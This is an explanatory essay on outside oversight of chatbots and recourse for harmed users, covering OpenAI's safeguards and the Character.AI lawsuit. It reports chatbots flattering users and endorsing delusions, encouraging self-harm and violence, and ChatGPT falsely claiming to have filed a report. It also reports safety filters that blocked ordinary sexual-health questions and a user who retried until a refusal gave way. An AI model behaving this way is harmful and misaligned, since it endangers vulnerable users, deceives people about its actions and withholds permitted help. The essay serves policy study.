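# Outside oversight of chatbots and recourse for the people they harm

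## How chatbots can harm users, and what oversight and recourse mean

A chatbot is software that gives open-ended answers in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week for work and study, for advice about health and money, and for company. Some of those conversations end in harm, and users, families and public officials have begun to hold the companies that make chatbots responsible through lawsuits and legislation. These disputes raise the questions of whether people outside the company should check a chatbot's safety, as inspectors check lifts and drug factories, and what people can do if a chatbot has already harmed them.

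### Companions, assistants and the companies behind them

A companion chatbot is designed or able to sustain a friend-like or romantic relationship with a user over many conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a review of five companion apps, cites figures of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is offered for many tasks, from fixing code to planning meals, rather than as a friend or partner.

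Users pay little attention to whether a chatbot is labelled an assistant or a companion. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 frequent users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30 people. Replika is a companion whose users choose its name, its looks and whether it is a friend or a partner. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. The two kinds of product also increasingly run on the same underlying systems, so *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes them by purpose and defines a companion as a system that someone has set up to serve a relationship.

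This overlap makes it awkward for lawmakers to define which products a rule covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by keeping up a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or similar business purposes, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. Under this wording, a general-purpose assistant can count as a companion regardless of how it is advertised.

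The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. It may have trained the model itself, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, or it may rent a model from a developer and add its own name and instructions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says California's definition of an operator includes any entity that deploys a companion chatbot, even one that somebody else built. When the operator and developer are different companies, the operator handles a harmed user's complaint, but the developer may be the only one able to retrain the model.

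### What goes wrong

The most serious allegation is that chatbots encourage self-harm, and families have sued both Character.AI and OpenAI over it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a rare set of actual conversations, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot often acknowledged the feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged them a third of the time. The logs show that chatbots open to the public have produced such replies, but not how common the replies are, since the sample is only 19 people who came forward because something had gone wrong.

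Chatbots can also reinforce delusions, which are beliefs that stay fixed despite contrary evidence. Researchers suspect that one cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from affected people and those close to them. Clinicians found signs of delusion in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. The most common belief was that the AI was conscious. People described isolation, broken relationships, lost jobs and hospital stays. However, nobody verified the accounts, and about a third of the people had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether the chatbots caused the illness. For the same reason, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis"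 to the popular "AI psychosis".

One unusually well-documented case involves medical advice. A 60-year-old man in Seattle who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour had poisoned him, and stayed in hospital for three weeks. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that his doctors measured bromide in his blood at roughly 230 times the normal range. When they asked ChatGPT similar questions, it made the same suggestion with no health warning. It is less certain what the man originally read. The doctors thought the chatbot had probably described the swap for other purposes, such as cleaning, according to their case report, which 404 Media quotes in *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

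Sexual content is another worry when users are minors. Internal documents at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reportedly depicted its chatbot in "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

False information that costs people money gets fewer headlines, as do leaks of private conversations. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms. Some people complained of incorrect tax advice, an error the taxpayer may end up paying for. About 74,000 posts concerned privacy. One user reported that an AI tool had displayed access keys and internal web addresses from another customer's system. Another had used a chatbot as a therapist, deleted the account, and was still terrified that the conversations would leak. Many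 such posts describe a fear rather than an event, and the researchers treat all of them as imperfect evidence. Still, few of these complaints would have reached a newspaper or a court.

### Why designers cannot rule harm out

Operators have their own safeguards against harm, such as extra training, filters, referrals to crisis lines and parental controls. These lower the risk but cannot eliminate it, because nobody writes a chatbot's answers in advance. The model calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers shift those likelihoods by training the model on better and worse replies, but they cannot inspect the finished model to confirm that it will never produce a given sentence.

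Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small, openly available models, 20 times each, with varying degrees of randomness. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once between refusing, partly complying and fully complying. Testing each request only once would have missed these changes. But they were concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, and decisions were most consistent for the 15 requests about self-harm. Randomness alone is therefore a weak explanation for the worst cases, at least on small models and with blunt, one-off requests.

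Testers also cannot try every conversation a user might have with a chatbot. Even if a user could say only ten different things at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could run in 10³⁰ ways, and real users have far more options. Testers have to sample, and their results depend on which users they think of. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports conversations with Replika in which the testers played people with particular vulnerabilities. Replika would have looked much safer without the persona with an eating disorder, which got harmful replies 26.6% of the time overall and 62.5% of the time in two of its scenarios. The persona with depression got harmful replies 11.6% of the time.

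Even a very rare failure can affect many people. Morrin and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If each user had one conversation a week and one in a million conversations went badly wrong, that would be about 900 people every week.

Harm can also build up over a long conversation, which a typical safety test can miss because it grades one reply to one alarming message. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) instead sent 30 messages, one a day, to each of 15 models. The imaginary user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and slid gradually towards psychosis. GPT-4o began to treat the situation as a possible illness on day 22. Four models never did, and kept engaging with the delusions for the whole month. Even models that recognised a possible illness did not always protect the user. GPT-5.1 Instant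 had settled on a clinical reading by day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised illness and urged the user to disengage on day 3, which the researchers classed as a different kind of failure because it medicalised the user's troubles too early. Each model went through one fixed script once, and several of these models are now old, so the ranking deserves little weight. The study is better evidence that a conversation as a whole can do damage even when each reply looks harmless.

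People's use of the product also changes over those weeks. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 American adults who relied on general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Most had started by using them for work, school or planning and had drifted into confiding in them, often without noticing. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening," one participant said. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots' claims to be sentient and declarations of romantic interest were much more frequent in longer conversations. They could not tell whether these messages prolong conversations or become more common because conversations are long. An operator that tests only the advertised use in short sessions will see neither the drift into confiding nor the increase in these messages.

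### Preventing the next harm and repairing the last one

Some harm will get past any safeguard, so what happens outside the company matters. External oversight is examination or control of an operator by someone it does not employ or direct, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court. It is mainly used to prevent future harm. Recourse is any route by which a harmed person can complain, get an answer, have something corrected or obtain compensation, and it mainly repairs harm already done. Recourse can also help prevent harm, because the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to fix its product, and accumulated complaints help inspectors decide where to look.

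A system can have oversight without recourse, or the reverse. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, exercised oversight by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. But the FTC used a power meant for wide-ranging studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, and the inquiry offered injured children no recourse. A company that pays an injured customer in exchange for silence, on the other hand, provides recourse without any outsider examining the product. Many users seem to get neither. When Rowe and colleagues sorted the Reddit posts in their study by topic, the lack of human recourse, appeal and customer support emerged as a separate category of harm.

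### The legal terms

Lawsuits over chatbots mostly rely on legal ideas that courts developed for other products and services. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show what a careful company would have done, such as testing for a known danger, and that this company did less. Under strict liability, the maker is responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The dispute is then over whether the product was defective and, with software, whether it is a "product" at all.

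US law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, like the one bottle in a batch with cracked glass. A design defect is a danger in the plan itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger or how to avoid it. Design and warning defects fit chatbots best. A family might argue that the operator should have built the chatbot to end certain conversations, or should have told parents what it could say.

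Causation is the link between the fault and the injury. A court asks whether the harm would have happened without the fault. It also asks whether the harm was a close and foreseeable enough result of the fault, which lawyers call proximate cause. A California Assembly analysis of a later bill on companion chatbots lists physical, financial, psychological and privacy harms, and counts them only if use of the chatbot "proximately caused" them. In the bromide case, a blood test tied the man's illness to the bromide, but whether ChatGPT's answer led him to eat it is open to argument if the answer was about cleaning. Causation is even harder to prove in cases of suicide and psychosis, because the person may have been ill beforehand and may have turned to the chatbot for that reason. A court has to decide the question for one person from whatever records survive, and a study of 185 reports cannot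 settle it in general.

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue a company under consumer-protection law, whether or not an injured person does. The suit can target unfair or deceptive conduct, such as advertising a chatbot as safe for children when it is not. It can lead to penalties and a court order to change the product, though the money may go to the state rather than the people who were hurt. Attorneys general can also apply pressure without suing. Moore and colleagues note that 42 of them wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards. Some statutes also include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach themselves.

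Many lawsuits end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays or promises something and the claimant drops the case. Settling spares a family years of litigation and the risk of losing. But usually no court decides who was right, and the terms are often confidential.

### Six questions, tried on a car seat

Lawsuits, audits and recalls look very different, but we can compare them by asking the same six questions about each. Suppose the buckle on a child's car seat bought in the United States opens in a crash.

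1. Who learns of the harm? The parents know at once and can tell the maker. If the maker finds a safety defect, it must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency.
2. Who outside examines it? The agency's engineers can buy the same seat in a shop and test it.
3. Who can order a change? The agency can order a recall if the maker does not start one.
4. Where can the user complain? The maker has a customer service desk, and the agency takes complaints from the public.
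5. Who pays? In a recall the maker repairs or replaces the seat free of charge. For an injury, the family can sue for damages.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? The family has the seat. Once it sues, its lawyers can also demand the maker's design files and test results.

Most of these answers depend on the seat in the shop still matching the one in the wrecked car, even a year later. A chatbot changes over time. The Seattle doctors learned of ChatGPT's part only because their patient told them, and they could still reproduce the bad suggestion when they tried. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026 for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, none repeated the mistake, though their answers left things out. That is good for the next person who asks, but someone who has already been hurt may find no trace of the fault in today's product. The proof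 lies in old conversations and old versions of the model, and the operator holds much of it.

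## What a company's own safeguards achieve: OpenAI and users in distress

OpenAI is a useful first case because it has published estimates of how many of its users are in distress and has described some of its mistakes. Between spring 2025 and autumn 2026 it reworked ChatGPT's safeguards several times. Lawsuits and bad publicity pressured it to act, but OpenAI itself decided what to change, how to test the changes and what to publish.

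### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to changes in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies, and for this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

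The checks before launch did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

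A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, gives a harsher account of the decision. According to the investigation, the new version won its trial because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned against it, but managers approved it for the sake of engagement. OpenAI's own account mentions "positive signals" from users, which could mean that they liked the model or used it more.

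OpenAI's investigators also looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to the reprint in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Earlier research with MIT had suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small, and the idea lapsed for months, according to another extract from the investigation, MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

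### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that month, describes several layers of safeguards. The company trains its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and point people to a crisis line. Separate programs called classifiers sort text by how dangerous it looks and block replies that break the rules. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team reads the conversation and may call the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

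OpenAI also admitted two weaknesses in the statement. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a passage was and let it through, and the effects of safety training could fade over a long exchange. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentioned suicide, then many messages later produce an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This gap is serious because a user in crisis may well be having a long conversation.

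In September OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models applied its safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). It introduced parental controls the same month. It also built up a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists and set up a Council on Well-Being and AI. Both groups advise OpenAI, and nothing in its descriptions of them suggests that either can block a release.

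### How many people, and how often the answers fail

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of crisis and how well its newest model, an updated GPT-5, responded to them. The table takes its percentages from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The head counts apply those percentages to the more than 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026).

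| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 900 million users | Automated score on hard test cases: August GPT-5, then October GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
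| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the percentages, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people. If ChatGPT badly failed one in 10,000 of those people, it would fail 120 a week. With 900 million users, it would fail 135 a week, or about 7,000 a year. To fail only one a week at that size, it would need a failure rate of one in 1.35 million. The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, since the real rate can't be worked out from OpenAI's figures, and a bad answer does not always lead to an injury.

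ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* misreads OpenAI's 91% test score when it reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. The score covers everything OpenAI wants from a reply, and a helpline referral is only one part of that. OpenAI had also deliberately filled the test with conversations likely to draw a bad answer, and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

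The improvement is probably real. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in actual use, and the clinicians' ratings also showed improvement. Outside OpenAI, the MIT lab also found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates technology for families, tested four leading chatbots with clinicians at Stanford. It acknowledged that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, though they still missed many other conditions that affect teenagers.

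The value of the improvement is harder to judge. OpenAI defined a good answer, chose the test cases, built the automated grader and decided what to publish. The clinicians who rated more than 1,800 replies came from its own network. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time, when two people choosing at random would agree half the time. A score of 91% therefore means that the model usually followed OpenAI's written standard, on which experts differ. None of the figures measure what happened to the users afterwards.

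Later numbers are even harder to interpret. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that a set of updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. These were internal tests, and OpenAI gave no starting level, so the rise could have been from 40% to 60%, for example, or from 60% to 90%. Yet in October 2025 OpenAI had put its models' reliability in difficult long conversations above 95%, which leaves no room for a 50% rise. The two tests must differ, or OpenAI counted improvement in another way. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, but outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether ChatGPT became safer between the two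 dates. The May update also gave no new estimate of how many users are in crisis.

OpenAI explains why detection is so difficult. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 would show such signs. The classifier would flag 135 of them, along with about 1,000 people who were not planning suicide. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag far fewer people but miss more of the 150. OpenAI currently decides how to balance these errors.

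### Alerts that parents did not get

OpenAI faces the same choice when it decides whether to alert a parent. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, which lets the parent set quiet hours and switch off certain features. Teenagers can unlink the accounts, but the parent then gets a notice, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* explains. OpenAI also alerts parents in situations it considers high-risk.

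In August 2026, OpenAI went further by introducing ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. It is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also added parental alerts about eating disorders and began publishing test results for under-18s.

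Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and in October it rated the chatbot an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But testers who openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts triggered no alerts, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. Not every prompt should have set off an alert, so two alerts in 450 prompts is not a failure rate, and adults posing as teenagers on new accounts may not write as real teenagers do. Still, a parent would expect the feature to send an alert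 for at least one of those new accounts.

OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing its own records. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the missing facts: how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, how often the system fails to send one, and how well it spots teenagers who lie about their age. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). It has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), and will again decide what to include.

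### What happens when users complain

Users sometimes notice failures that the classifiers miss, so their complaints could be a good source of warnings. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, became paranoid over about three weeks of conversations with ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Once he had recovered, he wanted OpenAI to fix the problem for other people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full conversations and what came of Brooks's complaint, and *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) draws on his analysis. ChatGPT's messages had falsely indicated that it had filed a report for Brooks. When he wrote to the support team, he received stock replies about personalisation settings and the tendency of models to make things up. He could not tell whether anyone with the power to change anything had read his complaint.

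Other users describe similar treatment. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) draws on November 2025 interviews with 20 adults who had used AI companions for four months to five years. The participants were unpaid and were recruited from Reddit communities devoted to relationships with AI companions. Some used companion chatbots such as Replika and Nomi.AI, while others had made a companion out of ChatGPT or another general-purpose assistant.

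One participant, P10, had been using a Nomi.AI companion to work through emotions when it began to introduce a sexual fetish. P10 contacted support and tried fixes from Reddit, but nothing stopped it, and P10 deleted the companion after two or three weeks. P10 said that when people raised such problems in the company's forums, the lead developer suggested they had prompted the behaviour themselves, and critical posts disappeared. Technical faults also kept P10 from posting through some reporting channels. Another participant, P1, got what they called a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suspected them of trying to break the safeguards. P11 had filed a formal disability-discrimination complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month.

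These are the users' own accounts, and the researchers did not ask the companies for theirs. Only a few of the 20 users described trying to report a problem. The sample also leaves out most people who quit after a bad experience, so it may miss the worst cases as well as satisfied customers who never complained. The accounts show several ways complaints can fail, at more than one company, but not how often they do.

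A much larger study looks at what companies and others do after something goes wrong. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. The researchers used a language model to identify the reported responses and could classify 6,893 entries. Many of the responses did not fit an existing MIT list of safety measures, so they added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and "Avoidance & Denial". At least one of these appeared in 77 to 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database. That figure includes lawsuits, product restrictions and payments, so it does not show how often companies denied responsibility. The researchers did not check whether the responses took place as reported or did any good. News reports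 will also seldom include complaints like P10's, which went no further than a support inbox.

OpenAI does have a formal appeal process for one group. People whose accounts it has banned can get the decision reviewed, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Pendse and colleagues propose a comparable process for people harmed by a chatbot, in which staff at a reporting hub would investigate what went wrong and explain it to the person. They compare this to health insurance, where patients who are refused a treatment can appeal to the insurer and then ask for an independent review. OpenAI could set up the hub alone, but someone outside the company would have to do the independent review.

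### The argument for outside checks

The case for outside oversight begins with the harm that occurs despite a company's safeguards. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes OpenAI's statement about its parental controls that guardrails "help, but they're not foolproof". Some remaining harm would not justify outside oversight on its own, since ladders and aspirin also cause some harm despite safeguards.

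Chatbots differ in how much of the evidence the operator holds. Outsiders can test the public product, as Common Sense Media did, but only OpenAI can count missed alerts across all its users. Even OpenAI learns only about the problems it looks for, and in spring 2025 it was not looking for distress. An outside body could require an operator to start counting such cases.

The operator also gains when people use the product more. If the New York Times account is right, this incentive directly affected the GPT-4o decision. OpenAI denies that it aims to hold people's attention, and it withdrew the update quickly. Heavy users can be expensive to serve, so more use does not always mean more profit. But even if everyone acts in good faith, a team that finds a safety problem has to persuade colleagues whose results depend on growth, and both answer to the same managers.

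Finally, a company can take back a voluntary promise. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would have allowed erotica for verified adults, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Advisers had reportedly warned about a "sexy suicide coach", and the age checks were wrong more than 10% of the time, according to *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots*, in the newsletter fathomai. OpenAI presented the retreat as a business decision, and the newsletter points out that no rule would stop it from reversing that decision. Fathom, which publishes the newsletter, promotes independent testing bodies, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument holds. It also applies to OpenAI's promise after April 2025 to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

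Together these premises show that the public has weak grounds for relying on an operator's word. Most of the disagreement is over two questions they leave open: whether outsiders would do better, and whether they would prevent enough harm to justify the cost.

A separate moral argument holds that a company that knowingly releases a product that still carries some risk owes something to the people who get hurt, even if it took every reasonable care. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker did nothing wrong but should still pay the owner. OpenAI may likewise be right to offer ChatGPT, but it knows that some answers will fail. The company and hundreds of millions of users gain from the release, while a few people bear the loss.

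The comparison is imperfect because the cabin's owner agreed to nothing, whereas most adults who use ChatGPT chose to. But they chose without knowing the odds, and a 13-year-old can hardly accept such a risk. The argument also applies only to harm the chatbot caused, which may be impossible to establish. The repair need not always be money, since Brooks asked for a fix and a proper answer.

### What operators can say in reply

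Operators know their systems better than anyone else. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within days and could reverse it, and no agency would have moved as fast. This is a good reason to let operators design their safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them be the only judges of how well those safeguards work, since OpenAI also overruled staff who sensed the problem before launch.

Concern for its reputation also gives a company some reason to fix problems. Public ridicule of the flattering model helped to get it withdrawn, but everyone could see the flattery. When parents don't receive an alert they should have, they don't know it is missing, so there is no outcry. Public pressure can also push against caution, as it did when users protested at the loss of GPT-4o later that year.

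Critics of outside checks are right that outsiders are slow. Common Sense Media published its assessment seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens launched, and an annual inspection would have missed the April 2025 update. Requiring approval for every new version would delay fixes as well as faulty updates. Slowness matters much less if companies must keep records and hand them over later, because an investigator can read a log of missed alerts months after the event.

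Users also bear some responsibility, since some evade the safeguards on purpose. P13, another of Eom and colleagues' interviewees, described pressing the retry button until a refused request went through. A court might reasonably hold that against an adult who was later harmed. Holding someone responsible is harder when they are in crisis. Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that acute distress makes people quicker to accept new information as fact and to act on it, especially when it seems to come from an authority. Eom's participants often understood the risk of dependence but carried on because they valued what they were getting.

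The most serious objection is that more caution can take away support that people rely on. P11 complained to OpenAI after ChatGPT switched to a safety mode with a different tone and a blue badge. P11 "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling". P19 ran into filters while asking about female sexual health. Other users told researchers that they felt rejected when a chatbot cut them off, and some then found ways around the safeguards, which left them less protected than before. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) makes a related case for teenagers, comparing a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18.

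In Fathom's polling, 59% of Americans still favoured restricting or labelling companions when told that this could limit access for lonely people. But majority support doesn't reduce the loss to those lonely people. An outside check that counted only dangerous replies would push operators to flag more of the 1,000 people in the earlier example who were in no danger. The check would need to count people who were wrongly flagged as well as people in danger who were missed.

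The replies therefore weaken the case for having outsiders approve each new model, but they have much less effect on the case for letting outsiders verify an operator's figures and review how it handles complaints.

### The six questions, with only the operator to turn to

Someone whom ChatGPT harmed, and who had nothing but OpenAI's own arrangements to rely on, would get these answers.

1. Who learns of the harm? OpenAI does, if a classifier flags the conversation or the user reports it. A parent may get an alert if the accounts are linked.
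2. Who outside examines it? Nobody has to. Clinicians advise OpenAI at its invitation, and groups such as Common Sense Media can test the public product.
3. Who can order a change? Only OpenAI's own management.
4. Where can the user complain? To customer support, with no promise of an investigation. Banned users can appeal.
5. Who pays? The user bears the loss unless OpenAI volunteers to pay.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? Users can share their own conversations, as Brooks did. OpenAI decides whether anyone sees its test results, alert records and internal warnings.

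## The lawsuits against Character.AI, from first ruling to bankruptcy

Someone who gets no useful answer from a chatbot's operator can sue. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her case led to an early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product and whether its replies are free speech. The case then ended in a confidential settlement, and the company filed for bankruptcy nine months after the parties announced the settlement.

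### What Megan Garcia alleged

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with AI characters, including fictional figures, celebrities and inventions of other users. Most people also use the name for the company that makes it, Character Technologies. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, which had refused to release a chatbot model they developed. In August 2024 Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the company's model and rehired both men. Garcia sued the company, the two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. She later agreed to drop Alphabet from the suit.

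The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises Garcia's allegations. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on the television series Game of Thrones. Some conversations were romantic and sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to it, and another claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia alleged that he exchanged affectionate messages with a character moments before he took his own life in February 2024.

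She argued that the company had released a defective product, failed to warn parents, acted negligently and deceived its users. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, an American judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. Conway therefore heard no evidence about whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

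### Which claims survived

Conway's decision, filed on 21 May 2025, let most of the case continue.

| Claim | The dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective product | Is the app a product at all? | Survived, as far as it concerned the app's design |
| Failure to warn | Did Garcia have to show that she usually read warnings? | Survived. She had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger |
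| Negligence | Did the defendants owe Sewell any care? | Survived. By releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual acts online for under-16s | Did the messages amount to a simulated sexual act? | Survived, because neither side had argued the point properly |
| Deceptive trade practices | Did Sewell believe the characters were real? | Survived. Garcia had alleged that he did, and that many characters insisted they were people |
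| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Was the conduct outrageous, and did the defendants direct it at Garcia? | Dismissed |

The negligence ruling matters for later cases because the law does not usually hold one person responsible for another's suicide. An exception covers hospitals and others who have custody of the person. Garcia argued that the company's control over the app was comparable to custody, but she cited no authority for this, and Conway relied on the broader rule that whoever creates a foreseeable danger must take care to reduce it.

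### When an app counts as a product

Strict liability in Florida applies only to products, and the legal text that the state's courts follow lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. They rejected product claims over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing, and over the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons.

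Conway found a closer comparison in a Florida suit against Lyft, the ride-hailing company. A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who alleged that the design of the driver's app was distracting. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app rather than from any idea expressed in it.

Garcia had complained about the content of the conversations, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and about the app's design. She objected that the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway classed these as design choices and held that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Conway therefore treated the app as a product for claims based on its design, but not for claims based on the ideas in a conversation.

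Conway decided only that a jury could be asked whether the model or the app was defective, which is narrower than some of the commentary suggests. For example, the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, describes the core issue in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) as whether the underlying language model is a defective product.

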